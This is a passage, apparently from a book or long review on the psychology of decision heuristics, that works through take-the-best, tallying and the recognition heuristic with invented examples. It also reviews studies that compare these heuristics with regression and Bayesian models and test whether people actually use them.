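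Tallying ignores validity. The person counts the features in each city's favor and chooses the city with more. The recognition heuristic requires even less knowledge. If the person has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses that one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein made this the first step of take-the-best, so a person looks up cues only when she recognizes both cities.

Here are six invented cities, with three cues.

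| City | Population | Soccer team | Fast trains | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | yes | no | yes |
| B | 600,000 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 400,000 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 250,000 | yes | no | no |
| E | 150,000 | no | no | yes |
| F | 100,000 | no | no | no |

The soccer cue discriminates in nine of the 15 pairs and is wrong only for the pair C and D, so its validity is 8/9, or 0.89. The train cue is right in six of the eight pairs it discriminates (0.75) and the university cue in six of nine (0.67).

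Take-the-best gets 13 of the 15 pairs right. It gets the pair C and D wrong because of the soccer-team cue, and the pair A and B wrong because both have a team but only B has fast trains. It looks up an average of 1.5 cues per pair. Tallying looks up all three cues, gets 11 pairs right and ties on the other four, so if it guesses on those, it also averages 13 right.

Suppose a person knows none of these facts but has heard of A, C and D. In nine pairs she recognizes only one of the two cities, and choosing that city is right in seven of them. She guesses on the other six pairs and averages 10 correct answers overall. If she then learned the names of the other three cities and nothing else, she would guess every time and average 7.5.

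### When knowing less helps

This loss can happen even to people who know some facts about the cities. Suppose that a person recognizes a share *p* of a large set of cities. Let *α* be the validity of recognition and *β* the share of pairs she gets right when she recognizes both cities. Her overall accuracy is

*2p(1 − p)α + p²β + (1 − p)²/2*.

If *α* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.7, she gets 72.5 percent right when she recognizes three-quarters of the cities but only 70 percent when she recognizes them all. Each new name turns pairs she would have judged by recognition into pairs she has to judge by less accurate knowledge. If *β* stays constant as she learns more names, this less-is-more effect appears whenever *α* is greater than *β*.

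In a survey of 26 Chicago undergraduates, the German cities the students recognized were larger than those they didn't in about 80 percent of comparisons. Gigerenzer and Goldstein built this figure into simulated people, who scored at most about 77 percent with take-the-best. Those who reached that score did not recognize every city.

The recognition heuristic also performed well in some harder tasks. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that it predicted the winners of Wimbledon matches in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings and the experts' seedings did. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports that portfolios of the most widely recognized companies matched and often beat those of professional stock pickers, though Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that the trial was short. The heuristic depends on fame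 being correlated with whatever the person is trying to judge. If she is judging the size of towns, it will mislead her about a small town that became famous for an accident, and it can't help her compare towns near home if she recognizes them all.

### Environments that suit each rule

Take-the-best makes the same choices as a weighted sum of cues when the weights follow the order of validity and each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, as with the weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 in the earlier example. Psychologists call such an environment noncompensatory because later cues can't compensate for an earlier one. If all the weights are equal, a city with two features should beat a city with one, and no weighted sum can do better than tallying.

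A cue with validity *v* has odds of *v/(1 − v)* of being right. Take-the-best is the best possible rule if the cues are independent of one another among pairs with the same answer and each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all the cues after it. Validities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.7 meet this condition, because their odds are 9, 3 and 2.33, and 9 exceeds 3 × 2.33, or 7. If the first validity were 0.8, its odds would be only 4, and it would be better to follow the two later cues when both disagreed with the first.

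With few cues, the rules seldom disagree. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight kinds of city and 28 pairs of different kinds. Take-the-best and tallying choose opposite cities in only one of these pairs, represented by C and D in the table. Tallying produces a tie in six others. More cues give the two rules more chances to differ.

Cues often overlap, which also favors take-the-best because a second cue that mostly repeats the first adds little. Multiple regression is the standard statistical method for choosing the weights that best fit known cases. Early work comparing tallying with regression found that tallying did well when the criterion was hard to predict, when there were no more than about ten cases per cue and when the cues were correlated. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had shown in 1974 that equal weights can predict about as well as regression weights, though when Dawes presented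 such results at conferences, distinguished colleagues told him they were impossible.

### Comparisons with regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods, including regression, that use all the cues. They simulated people who recognized anywhere from none to all of the 83 cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about those they recognized. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

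| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Tallying, with cues weighted by validity | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% |
| Tallying | 65.6% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 64.7% |
| Weighted sum that subtracts missing features | 62.3% |
| Unweighted sum that subtracts missing features | 62.1% |

Take-the-best looked up about 6 pieces of information per pair, while the methods that use everything looked up 20. But many of the simulated people recognized only some of the cities, and recognition then settled many pairs, so the similar scores at the top do not show that one good cue is as informative as nine. The two methods that scored lowest did so because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over a known city that lacked many features. They caught up completely when the researchers made them follow the recognition heuristic too.

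The simulation also gave the methods more knowledge than a person would have. Weighted tallying used the true validities, and regression used the actual populations, even of cities that the simulated person did not recognize. In a harder test, the methods learn from some cases and predict others. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test in 1999 with 20 data sets, on subjects from high-school dropout rates to the sleep of mammals. Half of the data sets came from a textbook on regression, so those were not chosen to favor the heuristics.

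Regression fit the cases it had learned from best, but take-the-best predicted new cases best, by at least two percentage points on average. Tallying also predicted new cases better than regression. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, while regression and tallying used 7.7. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer note that many of the 20 data sets were close to noncompensatory, which helped take-the-best, and that tallying did better than take-the-best on some data sets.

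### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with an idea from statistics. Imagine that a method learns from many different samples of the same environment. Its bias is the difference between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is how widely its answers scatter from sample to sample. Its expected squared error on new cases is then

*total error = bias² + variance + noise*,

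where noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove.

Suppose a cue adds 2 units to a prediction, and each observation measures this effect with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10. The average of 16 observations is an unbiased estimate of the effect, with a variance of 100/16, or 6.25. Ignoring the cue is the same as estimating the effect as zero, which has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Ignoring the cue therefore gives a lower expected squared error, even though the cue is informative. With 100 observations, the variance of the average falls to 1, and using the cue becomes better.

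A flexible method has more to estimate, so it has more variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. The more bends they allowed, the better each curve fitted its sample. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted best, because the more flexible ones also fitted random variation in the sample.

Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how cues depend on one another. A more thorough version, which Gigerenzer and Brighton call greedy, recalculates validities after each cue, using only the pairs still undecided. In the table of invented cities, the soccer cue leaves six pairs undecided. Among those, the university cue is right in all four pairs where it discriminates, and the train cue is right in three of four. The greedy version therefore moves the university cue ahead of the train cue and gets 14 of the 15 pairs right,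 while take-the-best gets 13.

But that order depends on a single pair. If B were slightly larger than A, the train cue would be right four times out of four and the university cue three times, and the greedy version would reverse their order. The ordinary validities would still rank the cues soccer, trains, university. In tests on the German cities, the greedy version predicted new cases worse than take-the-best did.

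Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed two artificial environments to see when each version predicts better. In one, any cue that discriminated was always right, as with hurdles when anyone who clears a high one also clears the lower ones. Take-the-best predicted better there. In the other, the cues were uncorrelated and noncompensatory, and the greedy version predicted better even though take-the-best had no bias. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both cases. So noncompensatory weights guarantee that take-the-best can represent the right choices, but not that it will learn them from a small sample faster than its rivals.

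A similar problem affects investors who try to calculate the best portfolio. In seven investment problems, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 optimizing methods with dividing money equally among the available funds. Although the optimizing methods had ten years of data for each forecast, none consistently earned better returns than the equal split, which requires no estimates and so has no estimation variance.

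### More flexible rivals

Regression assumes that the effects of cues add up, so beating it may not be very impressive. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, therefore tested take-the-best on the city task against methods that don't assume this. They used a small neural network, two models that judge a new pair by its similarity to remembered pairs, and C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees. Like take-the-best, a decision tree checks cues one at a time, but which cue it checks next can depend on what the earlier ones showed.

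Take-the-best did best when the methods had little data to learn from, and almost as well as the others when they had most or all of it. Chater and colleagues concluded that the city task does not distinguish well between methods and gives no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of the mind.

In 2006 Henry Brighton objected that Chater and colleagues had trained each method on a share of the 6,806 ordered pairs of cities and then scored it on all of them, which rewards a method for remembering its training pairs. The methods also rarely had to judge an unfamiliar city, because even a tenth of the pairs includes each city about 16 times. When Brighton trained the methods on some cities and tested them on others, take-the-best predicted better than all its rivals at every sample size, and he found similar results in most of the 20 data sets.

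This reply addresses the results that Chater and colleagues plotted but not a finding they mention in a footnote. In 1999, Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin found that two other methods, PROBEX and ridge regression, did better than take-the-best on small samples. PROBEX compares new cases with remembered ones. Ridge regression fits weights to the data but keeps them small unless there is strong evidence for larger ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton do not plot either method.

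Chater and colleagues also questioned whether looking up few cues makes a rule fast. A brain that works on many things in parallel might combine nine cues as quickly as it retrieves one, and people do combine many cues rapidly when they understand speech. This is a good objection when all the cues are already in memory, but it is weaker when people have to find each cue in the outside world, which Todd and Gigerenzer point out is often the case.

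### The cost of learning the order

Take-the-best requires knowing how the cues rank by validity. Calculating every validity in the city task takes 30,627 comparisons, nine cues for each of 3,403 pairs, and requires knowing the correct answer for every pair. Each decision is simple partly because this work is already done.

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer reply that ranking cues is still much easier than estimating regression weights, because it ignores the correlations between cues. They also say that natural selection, teaching or trial and error could supply a rough order, which is nearly as good as an exact one. Ranking by validity is not always best, and finding the best order of nine cues could mean trying all 362,880 possibilities.

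In the 1996 simulation, picking cues at random lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The loss was about 4 points when people recognized every city and knew every fact, which is the fairer comparison because recognition then gives no help. So the order of cues matters, but a person with a poor order can still do fairly well. Someone who doesn't know the order can also wait until two cues favor the same option. Natalia Karelaia found in 2006 that this rule is robust when cues are easy to look up.

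Leo Breiman and colleagues devised a decision tree for emergency rooms that classifies heart-attack patients by risk with at most three questions. It classifies patients with low blood pressure as high-risk immediately. Among the rest, patients aged 62.5 or under are low-risk, and older ones are high-risk only if they have sinus tachycardia, a rapid heartbeat. The tree was more accurate than standard statistical methods using up to 19 variables. A doctor can apply it in moments, but Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that building such a tree can take a lot of computation.

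### Heuristics as extreme Bayesian models

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, gave a different account of why ignoring information can help. A Bayesian model, like those of the foraging mice, starts from a prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data. Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of infinitely strong priors. Weakening the prior produces a continuous range of models, with ordinary regression at the other end.

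The earlier example of a cue that adds 2 units can show such a range. Suppose that a person's prior for the cue's effect is a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation *τ*. After *n* observations, the Bayesian estimate is the average observation multiplied by

*τ² / (τ² + 100/n)*.

If *τ* is zero, the estimate is always zero, so the person ignores the cue. If *τ* is infinite, the estimate is the plain average. If *τ* is 2.5, the person halves the average of 16 observations and multiplies the average of 100 observations by 0.86. The table gives the expected squared errors.

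| Treatment of the cue | 16 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it (*τ* = 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Moderate prior (*τ* = 2.5) | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Plain average (*τ* infinite) | 6.25 | 1.0 |

The moderate prior is best in both columns. Parpart and colleagues likewise found that intermediate models predicted better than either the heuristics or ordinary regression in all their simulations. They concluded that giving a weak cue less weight is better than ignoring it. In their view, heuristics work because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the environment, not because they are simple.

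Ridge regression works like the example, by pulling each weight toward zero. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) describes a method that pulls the weights toward a heuristic instead. It first fits tallying or take-the-best to the data, which gives each cue a weight *hᵢ*, and then chooses the regression weights *wᵢ* that minimize

*Σ (prediction error)² + θ Σ (wᵢ − hᵢ)²*.

When *θ* is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as *θ* grows, the weights approach those of the heuristic. A person who starts close to tallying could learn to rely more on the better cues as evidence builds up in this way.

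Parpart and colleagues agree with Gigerenzer and Brighton that a method with strong assumptions can beat a flexible one when data are scarce. But Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that beyond some point more information and computation typically reduce accuracy, even when they take no effort. In Parpart and colleagues' analysis, extra information reduces accuracy only when a method weights it wrongly, so a heuristic can beat regression but not a Bayesian model with a suitable prior.

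Accuracy then depends heavily on having a suitable prior. If the cue in the example added 20 units, a person with the moderate prior and 16 observations would have an expected squared error of about 102, compared with 6.25 for the plain average. Ignoring the cue would be worse, at 400. The proof also leaves out the time and effort needed to find information and do the calculations, and the intermediate models use every cue. A doctor who has to wait an hour for each test result may still do best to act on the first one that distinguishes two patients.

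## Evidence on whether people use these heuristics

A heuristic might work well for doctors even if no doctor uses it. Researchers can't directly observe how people decide, so they have to infer it from what people choose, what they look at and how long they take. Choices are the easiest of these to record, but they are also easy to misread, as a study of London magistrates shows.

In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami tried to predict whether magistrates in two courts would release a defendant unconditionally or make a punitive decision, such as custody. Her matching heuristic checks a few cues in a fixed order and predicts a punitive decision as soon as one cue favors it. If none does, it predicts unconditional bail. The cues that mattered were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report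 that the heuristic typically predicted about 88 percent of the decisions in cases that Dhami had not used to build it. The magistrates, however, said they weighed many things, as the law requires, including the seriousness of the crime and whether the defendant had a home.

The magistrates may have followed the simple rule without knowing it. But a rule that used all the cues also predicted their decisions well, so we can't tell from the decisions alone which cues they considered. Dhami found that the earlier decisions by police and prosecutors were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. This makes it more likely that the police and prosecutors' decisions influenced the magistrates, but it doesn't show that the magistrates ignored everything else.

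The psychologist Arndt Bröder also objected that the matching heuristic had one more adjustable parameter than its rivals. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) took up this criticism in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, which analyzed 639 cases from two traffic judges in Israel, both of whom declined to discuss how they reached their decisions. The researchers recorded 11 facts about each case, such as the number of previous offenses and whether the driver had a lawyer. They then fitted both the matching heuristic and a weighted sum of cues to some cases and tested them on others. Unlike in Dhami's study, the heuristic did not beat the weighted sum, but it came close while using only a fraction of the facts.

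### Classifying people by their choices

Researchers can learn more from people's choices by asking questions on which the candidate rules give different answers, but such questions are scarce. In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003), Newell and Shanks used four yes-or-no cues with validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, which allow 120 pairs of options. By their count, take-the-best and the best possible use of all four cues lead to different choices in only eight of these pairs.

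In 2003, Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published a method for deciding which strategy best fits a person's choices. It assumes the person follows one strategy throughout and makes mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose take-the-best and tallying disagree on 20 questions, and a person's answers match take-the-best on 17 of them. If she uses take-the-best and errs 15 percent of the time, the probability of her exact sequence of answers is 0.85¹⁷ × 0.15³, or about 0.0002. If she uses tallying, even an error rate of 50 percent, which amounts to guessing, gives only 0.5²⁰, or about 0.000001. Her answers are about 220 times as likely under take-the-best.

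Like any comparison of models, the method ranks only the strategies that the researcher includes, and it can't distinguish strategies that lead to the same choices. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* therefore extends it to decision times and confidence ratings, which may differ even when the choices are the same. In simulations, the extended method distinguished strategies if their effects on decision times and confidence were large enough.

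### Paying for cues

In the 1980s John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed Mouselab, a computer program that hides each piece of information in a box until a person opens it with the mouse. This form of process tracing lets researchers see which cues people look up, in what order and for how long. Someone who uses take-the-best should open the cues in order of validity and stop after the first one that discriminates between the options.

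In 2000, Bröder used a stock-market game to test whether people use take-the-best. Players chose between shares in two fictional companies and could pay to learn whether, for example, each company was well established. Bröder classified about 65 percent of the players as users of take-the-best when information was expensive, and only about 15 percent when it was cheap or free. But he had told the players how valid each cue was and made them buy the cues in order of validity, which probably encouraged them to use take-the-best.

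Newell and Shanks let players buy cues in any order. Players made 60 practice choices between shares with all the cues visible, then 120 choices in which each cue cost 1 penny and a correct answer earned 5 or 10 pence. In the first experiment, players had to learn the cues' validities. In the second and third, the researchers told them the order of the cues by validity. In the third, they also removed chance from the outcomes, so the share with the better cues overall always won. The table shows how often players kept buying after they had found a cue that discriminated between the shares. Under take-the-best, they would have stopped there.

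| Experiment | Players | Cues bought per choice | Kept buying after a discriminating cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 5 pence per correct answer | 8 | 1.36 | 15% |
| First, 10 pence per correct answer | 8 | 2.54 | 64% |
| Second, 5 pence, order of cues given | 12 | 2.39 | 44% |
| Third, 5 pence, order given, no chance | 24 | 1.95 | 25% |

Players varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, only one of the 16 followed take-the-best throughout, apart from reversing two cues with nearly equal validities. In the second, half the players described their strategy as mostly or completely consistent with take-the-best, and the purchases of all but two of them matched that description. In the third, one player never bought an unnecessary cue and earned £3.47, while another was right equally often but bought all four cues every time and earned 75 pence.

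Newell and Shanks report that 75 percent of the players in the third experiment used take-the-best. This figure appears to mean 12 of the 16 players, out of 24, who both bought the cues in the right order and ranked their usefulness correctly. The 12 appear to include one who guessed on 86 percent of the choices. Without that player, 11 of the 24, or 46 percent, followed the whole procedure.

The payoffs also make the first two experiments hard to interpret. A player who followed take-the-best would spend 208 pence on cues over the 120 choices, while one who bought no cues and guessed would earn about 300 pence. At 5 pence per correct answer, the first player would have to be right about 85 percent of the time to earn more, and even the best cue was right only 80 percent of the time. Two of the eight players in the first group guessed on 68 and 81 percent of their choices, so they weren't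 using take-the-best, but their strategy paid better. In the third experiment, take-the-best paid the most, about £3.50, compared with £3.00 for guessing and £1.20 for buying every cue.

Many people seem to want more evidence than the heuristic uses. Some players in the second experiment said they kept buying cues because the share with every cue in its favor still lost occasionally. In another experiment by Newell, Nicola Weston and Shanks, 38 percent of participants kept buying a cue that was objectively useless.

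People also don't always search in order of validity. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, describe experiments in which people with enough practice searched by a cue's success, which combines its validity with how often it discriminates. One way to measure success is the share of correct answers someone would get by using only that cue and guessing when it didn't discriminate. Among the German cities, the national-capital cue is always right but seldom discriminates, so its success is 51 percent. The university cue's success is about 61 percent, so someone who searches by success would check it before the capital cue.

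### Whether clicking makes people frugal

In a program like Mouselab, uncovering each cue takes time and effort even when it costs no money, which might push people toward heuristics they wouldn't otherwise use. Newell and Shanks's third experiment provides evidence that it does. On the eight pairs where take-the-best gives the wrong answer, 11 of the 24 players chose the wrong share every time on the computer. When the same players saw these pairs on paper, with all the cues visible and free, only two did.

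In 2008, Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch tested the Mouselab method by giving people short time limits, with the information either in plain view or hidden in boxes. When people could see everything at once, they very quickly made choices consistent with a weighted sum of the cues. Glöckner and Betsch argued that earlier studies had found simple strategies under time pressure because Mouselab slowed people's search, not because people couldn't combine the information.

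Eye tracking avoids most of this problem because a glance takes almost no effort. A camera records where people look and for how long while all the information stays in view. But people can pick up some information without looking straight at it, and may ignore what they do look at. People using Mouselab may also ignore information they uncover, although Newell and Shanks think it unlikely that players would pay for cues they didn't intend to use.

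The click-to-reveal method probably exaggerates how often people use take-the-best when all the information is in front of them. But it doesn't force them to use the heuristic, since players in the stock-market game typically began by buying more information than take-the-best requires. Hidden boxes may also represent many real decisions better than a full display, since a doctor, for example, has to order a test before seeing its result.

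### Cues held in memory

Take-the-best was originally a model of how people search their memories, rather than information on a computer screen. Bröder and Schiffer studied this in 2003 with an invented criminal case. Participants memorized details about several suspects, such as their clothes, before receiving witness reports that showed which details mattered most. They then judged which suspect in each of a series of pairs was more likely to be the culprit.

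People used take-the-best much more often when they had to recall the cues from memory than when the cues were on a screen, which suggests that having to retrieve cues discourages people from using more of them, as having to pay for them does. They used it less when they had learned the cues as pictures than as words, perhaps because remembering a picture brings back several cues at once. When Newell and two colleagues compared pictures with words on a screen, so that nobody had to remember the cues, the format made no difference.

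A demanding second task also has different effects depending on whether people see the cues on a screen or recall them from memory. In a version of the stock-market game where take-the-best paid slightly better, Bröder and Schiffer asked half the players to count how often the number nine occurred in a stream of digits. Only 26 percent of these players used take-the-best, compared with 60 percent of the others. If adding up cues were hard work, the distraction should have made more players use take-the-best. Bröder and Newell infer that combining a few cues from a screen takes little effort, and that the distraction kept players from working out which strategy paid better. But when people had to retrieve the cues from memory, distraction made them use take-the-best more.

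### Response times

Decision times can distinguish strategies that lead to the same choices. If each cue's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, the validities from Newell and Shanks's game give weights of 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.80.

| What the cues show | Cues take-the-best checks | Net evidence for A |
|---|---|---|
| All four cues favor A | 1 | 4.1 |
| First cue favors A, second favors B, the others tie | 1 | 0.3 |
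| Only the fourth cue discriminates, and it favors A | 4 | 0.8 |

Someone who uses take-the-best should be equally quick on the first two pairs and slowest on the third. Someone who adds up all the evidence and finds close decisions harder should be quickest on the first pair and slowest on the second.

In 2007 Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky tested these two predictions using pairs of objects for which they differed. People learned from feedback to judge which of two objects had the higher value on some scale, in an environment where both strategies could lead to the same decisions. The vast majority had response times that fitted a version of take-the-best that allowed for errors and some variation in search order. In another condition, the task practically forced people to combine the cues, and their response times fitted the adding strategy, which indicates that the test can detect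 when people use it.

Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier reanalyzed response times from published experiments on cues held in memory. People whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when they would have had to retrieve more cues to find one that distinguished the options. The number of cues explained response times better than the similarity of the options or the difficulty of the decision. In one experiment, several people seemed to follow an even simpler rule, first retrieving whichever cue came to mind most easily.

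### Learning which strategy pays

If people have several strategies, they need some way to choose among them. One possibility is that they weigh the accuracy of each against the effort it takes. Another is that they learn from experience, as proposed by Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*. (The letters stand for strategy selection learning.) In this theory a person has an expectancy, *q*, for each strategy and uses take-the-best with probability

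*q_TTB / (q_TTB + q_sum)*,

where *q_sum* is the expectancy for the weighted sum. After each decision, the payoff from the strategy she used is added to that strategy's expectancy.

*The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) applied the theory to a game in which 24 people made 180 choices between shares. Each of six cues cost 1 penny, and a correct answer earned 7. Buying every cue would leave at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 on average, so anyone who weighed costs against benefits should have bought few cues from the start. The estimates indicated that the average player instead began with a slight preference for combining cues and used take-the-best with a probability of only 0.41. In the last third of the experiment, 11 players behaved most like take-the-best users, nine seemed to combine more evidence and four chose roughly at random.

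The average estimates gave the two strategies a combined starting expectancy of 126, about 52 for take-the-best and 74 for the weighted sum. If a player made ten correct choices with take-the-best and earned 5 pence on each after buying two cues, take-the-best's expectancy would rise to 102, and the probability of using it again would rise from 41 to 58 percent. After 100 such choices, that probability would be 88 percent.

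In the theory, people keep choosing a strategy with a large accumulated expectancy, so they rarely try another one and learn that it is better. This may explain why people are slow to change a strategy that has stopped working. Bröder and Schiffer changed the payoffs of the stock-market game after 80 choices, so that a different strategy became the best one. Most players stayed with the old strategy, and even a hint about the change helped only a little.

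In Rieskamp and Otto's own experiments, people moved toward take-the-best when a single cue determined the better option, and toward combining cues when they had to consider several. The theory assigned an average probability of 0.74 to 0.79 to the options people chose, compared with 0.71 in the reanalysis and 0.50 for guessing. This accuracy is only moderate, and Rieskamp cautions that a strategy's good fit does not prove that the person selected it.

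Bröder's experiments in 2003 also suggest that people adapt their strategies. He kept the price of information constant and varied how much a correct answer paid. Across 11 conditions from his and related studies, the more profitable take-the-best was compared with a weighted sum, the more people used it, with a correlation of 0.83. But in every condition, a sizable minority used the less profitable strategy. None of the 15 personality traits that Bröder and his colleagues tested explained who did so. In games where take-the-best paid better, the people who used it were slightly more intelligent than those who didn't, which again suggests that the hard part is finding the right strategy.

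### Whether recognition overrides other knowledge

In 2002, Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer claimed that when someone using the recognition heuristic recognizes only one of two objects, nothing else she knows about it can reverse her choice of that object. In one of their experiments, they taught American students that German cities with a major soccer team are usually larger, and that certain familiar cities had no such team. The students still chose the familiar city as the larger over an unfamiliar one about nine times in ten.

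A high rate of choosing the recognized city doesn't show that people rely on recognition alone. Suppose someone uses the recognition heuristic 60 percent of the time and otherwise thinks about what she knows, which leads her to the recognized city in three of every four cases. She will choose it 90 percent of the time. Benjamin Hilbig and Rüdiger Pohl therefore proposed in 2008 to look at when people depart from the heuristic. Someone who considers only recognition can't tell when it misleads her, so she should follow it equally often whether it is right or wrong. A person who chooses the recognized city in 95 percent of the pairs where it is larger but only 70 percent of those where it is smaller must be using other knowledge.

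Several groups have found that people use knowledge beyond recognition. Pachur, Bröder and Marewski set up conditions that should have been ideal for the heuristic, with cities that people knew from ordinary life and a strong link between recognition and size. Additional knowledge still affected the decisions of half the participants. In 2009 Hilbig and Pohl reported that decision times depended more on how much the evidence for the two objects differed than on whether a person recognized only one of them.

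Brain imaging adds a little evidence. In 2006 Kirsten Volz and colleagues scanned people as they judged which of two cities was larger. Part of the medial frontal cortex was more active when people's choices followed the recognition heuristic than when they didn't, and a second experiment indicated that recognition alone did not explain the difference. Because other studies had linked this region to judgments about oneself, the researchers suggested that people check whether the heuristic applies before they use it. But the same region is active in many kinds of task, so researchers can't tell from its activity which step a person is carrying out.

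The evidence supports a weaker claim than Goldstein and Gigerenzer's. Recognition is a powerful cue, and some people may rely on it alone, but many combine it with other cues.

### The priority heuristic for gambles

In 2006, Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig extended the idea of deciding by one reason to gambles. Their priority heuristic has three steps for choosing between two gambles with no possible losses.

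1. Compare the smallest amounts that each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, choose the gamble with the higher one.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those smallest amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where the smallest amount is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

Most people prefer a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The heuristic makes the same choice in one step, because the smallest possible payoffs, 3,000 and 0, differ by more than a tenth of the largest prize, or 400. Most people also prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Here the smallest payoff is 0 in both gambles, and its probabilities, 80 and 75 percent, are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic chooses the larger prize. Across 260 problems from earlier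 research, the heuristic predicted the majority's choice 87 percent of the time.

The priority heuristic also predicts that people will look at the smallest amounts in the two gambles, compare them and often stop there. Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen recorded people's search with a version of Mouselab in 2008 and found that they most often moved between an amount and its probability within the same gamble. Someone would do this to combine the two, which the heuristic never does. In 2011, Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold tracked people's eyes during 40 such choices, and the participants' choices, decision times and search all conflicted with the heuristic. The measurements didn't fit deliberate multiplication and addition either, and the researchers concluded that the participants combined the information partly automatically.

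Both studies are hard to reconcile with the priority heuristic as a general account of how people choose between gambles, but it may describe some choices. In 2013 Pachur, Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Brandstätter found that it predicted the direction of people's search better than a model that weighs amounts by their probabilities, though neither model predicted how often people looked at each item. In a second experiment, people seemed to rely on the heuristic more when the gambles were hard to choose between. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics* page, people are also more likely to ignore probabilities when the possible outcomes are upsetting, such as the side effects of a medicine, than when they are losses of money.

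### A toolbox or a single process

Gigerenzer's group compares the mind to a toolbox in which different heuristics suit different tasks. Glöckner and Betsch have argued that one automatic process can explain most of the same behavior. They model it as a network with a unit for each cue and each option. Each cue excites the option it favors and inhibits the other, and the two options inhibit each other. Activity also flows back from the options to the cues, so an option that gains an early lead strengthens the cues in its favor and weakens those against it. The network adjusts until it settles, and the more active option is the choice.

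In the network model, a decision takes longer when the cues conflict, however many there are. In 2012 Glöckner and Betsch found that giving people extra information could make them decide faster if it agreed with the rest. A person who checks cues one at a time should not speed up when there is more to check. This seems to contradict Bergert and Nosofsky's results, but their participants learned by trial and error which attributes mattered, while the network model's best evidence comes from tasks where people can see all the information at once. Each result may hold for its own kind of task.

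In *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004), Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins proposed a different single process, in which people add up evidence cue by cue and stop when the total in favor of one option reaches a threshold. If the threshold is just above zero, they stop at the first cue that favors one option, which is the take-the-best rule, and if it is very high, they check every cue.

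This account makes some of the differences between Newell and Shanks's players look less fundamental. Suppose two players buy cues in order of validity, with the weights 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.80 as before. A player with a threshold of 1 stops once the first or second cue discriminates, but if the third is the first to discriminate, she buys the fourth as well. She buys an extra cue in 16 of the 120 pairs, or 13 percent. Newell and Shanks treated anything up to 19 percent as ordinary error, so on this measure she would appear to use take-the-best. A player with a threshold of 1.2 also keeps buying when the second cue is the first to discriminate. She buys extra cues in 48 pairs, or 40 percent, and would appear to use a different strategy.

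Newell and his colleagues fitted a threshold model to individual players and found that it described them better than take-the-best or a full weighing of cues, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. But Bröder and Newell conclude that existing data can't settle the dispute, because almost any switch between strategies could also be explained as a change of threshold. A threshold model would also have to explain how people find a suitable threshold in a new task. The players who counted nines could still combine cues, but few of them discovered that one cue was enough.

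## Biases produced by rules suited to other environments

Players who paid for cues they didn't need lost money in the stock-market game, but a habit of checking further may serve them well in everyday life. Biologists make a similar argument about animals that seem to choose irrationally in experiments. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) presents the general form of this argument. Natural conditions vary but tend to last, so an animal's recent experience helps predict what it will meet next. Natural selection favors rules that exploit this pattern. Experimenters remove the pattern to keep their experiments simple, but the animals still apply the rules.

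The Bristol researchers call such rules ecologically rational, meaning that the rules fit the environment in which they evolved. Gigerenzer's group uses the same term for a weaker claim.

### Autocorrelated environments

An environment is positively autocorrelated if conditions at nearby times or places tend to be alike. Suppose that food is either plentiful or scarce, and that each day there is a probability *c₁* that plenty ends and a probability *c₂* that scarcity ends. The correlation between one day's conditions and the next day's is

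*1 − c₁ − c₂*.

If the daily probabilities of switching from plenty to scarcity and from scarcity to plenty are both 0.5, the correlation between one day's food supply and the next day's is zero, so today's supply does not help predict tomorrow's. If both probabilities are 0.02, the correlation is 0.96. A spell of plenty or scarcity then lasts 50 days on average, and conditions in ten days have an 83 percent chance of being the same as today's.

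### Food first met when hungry

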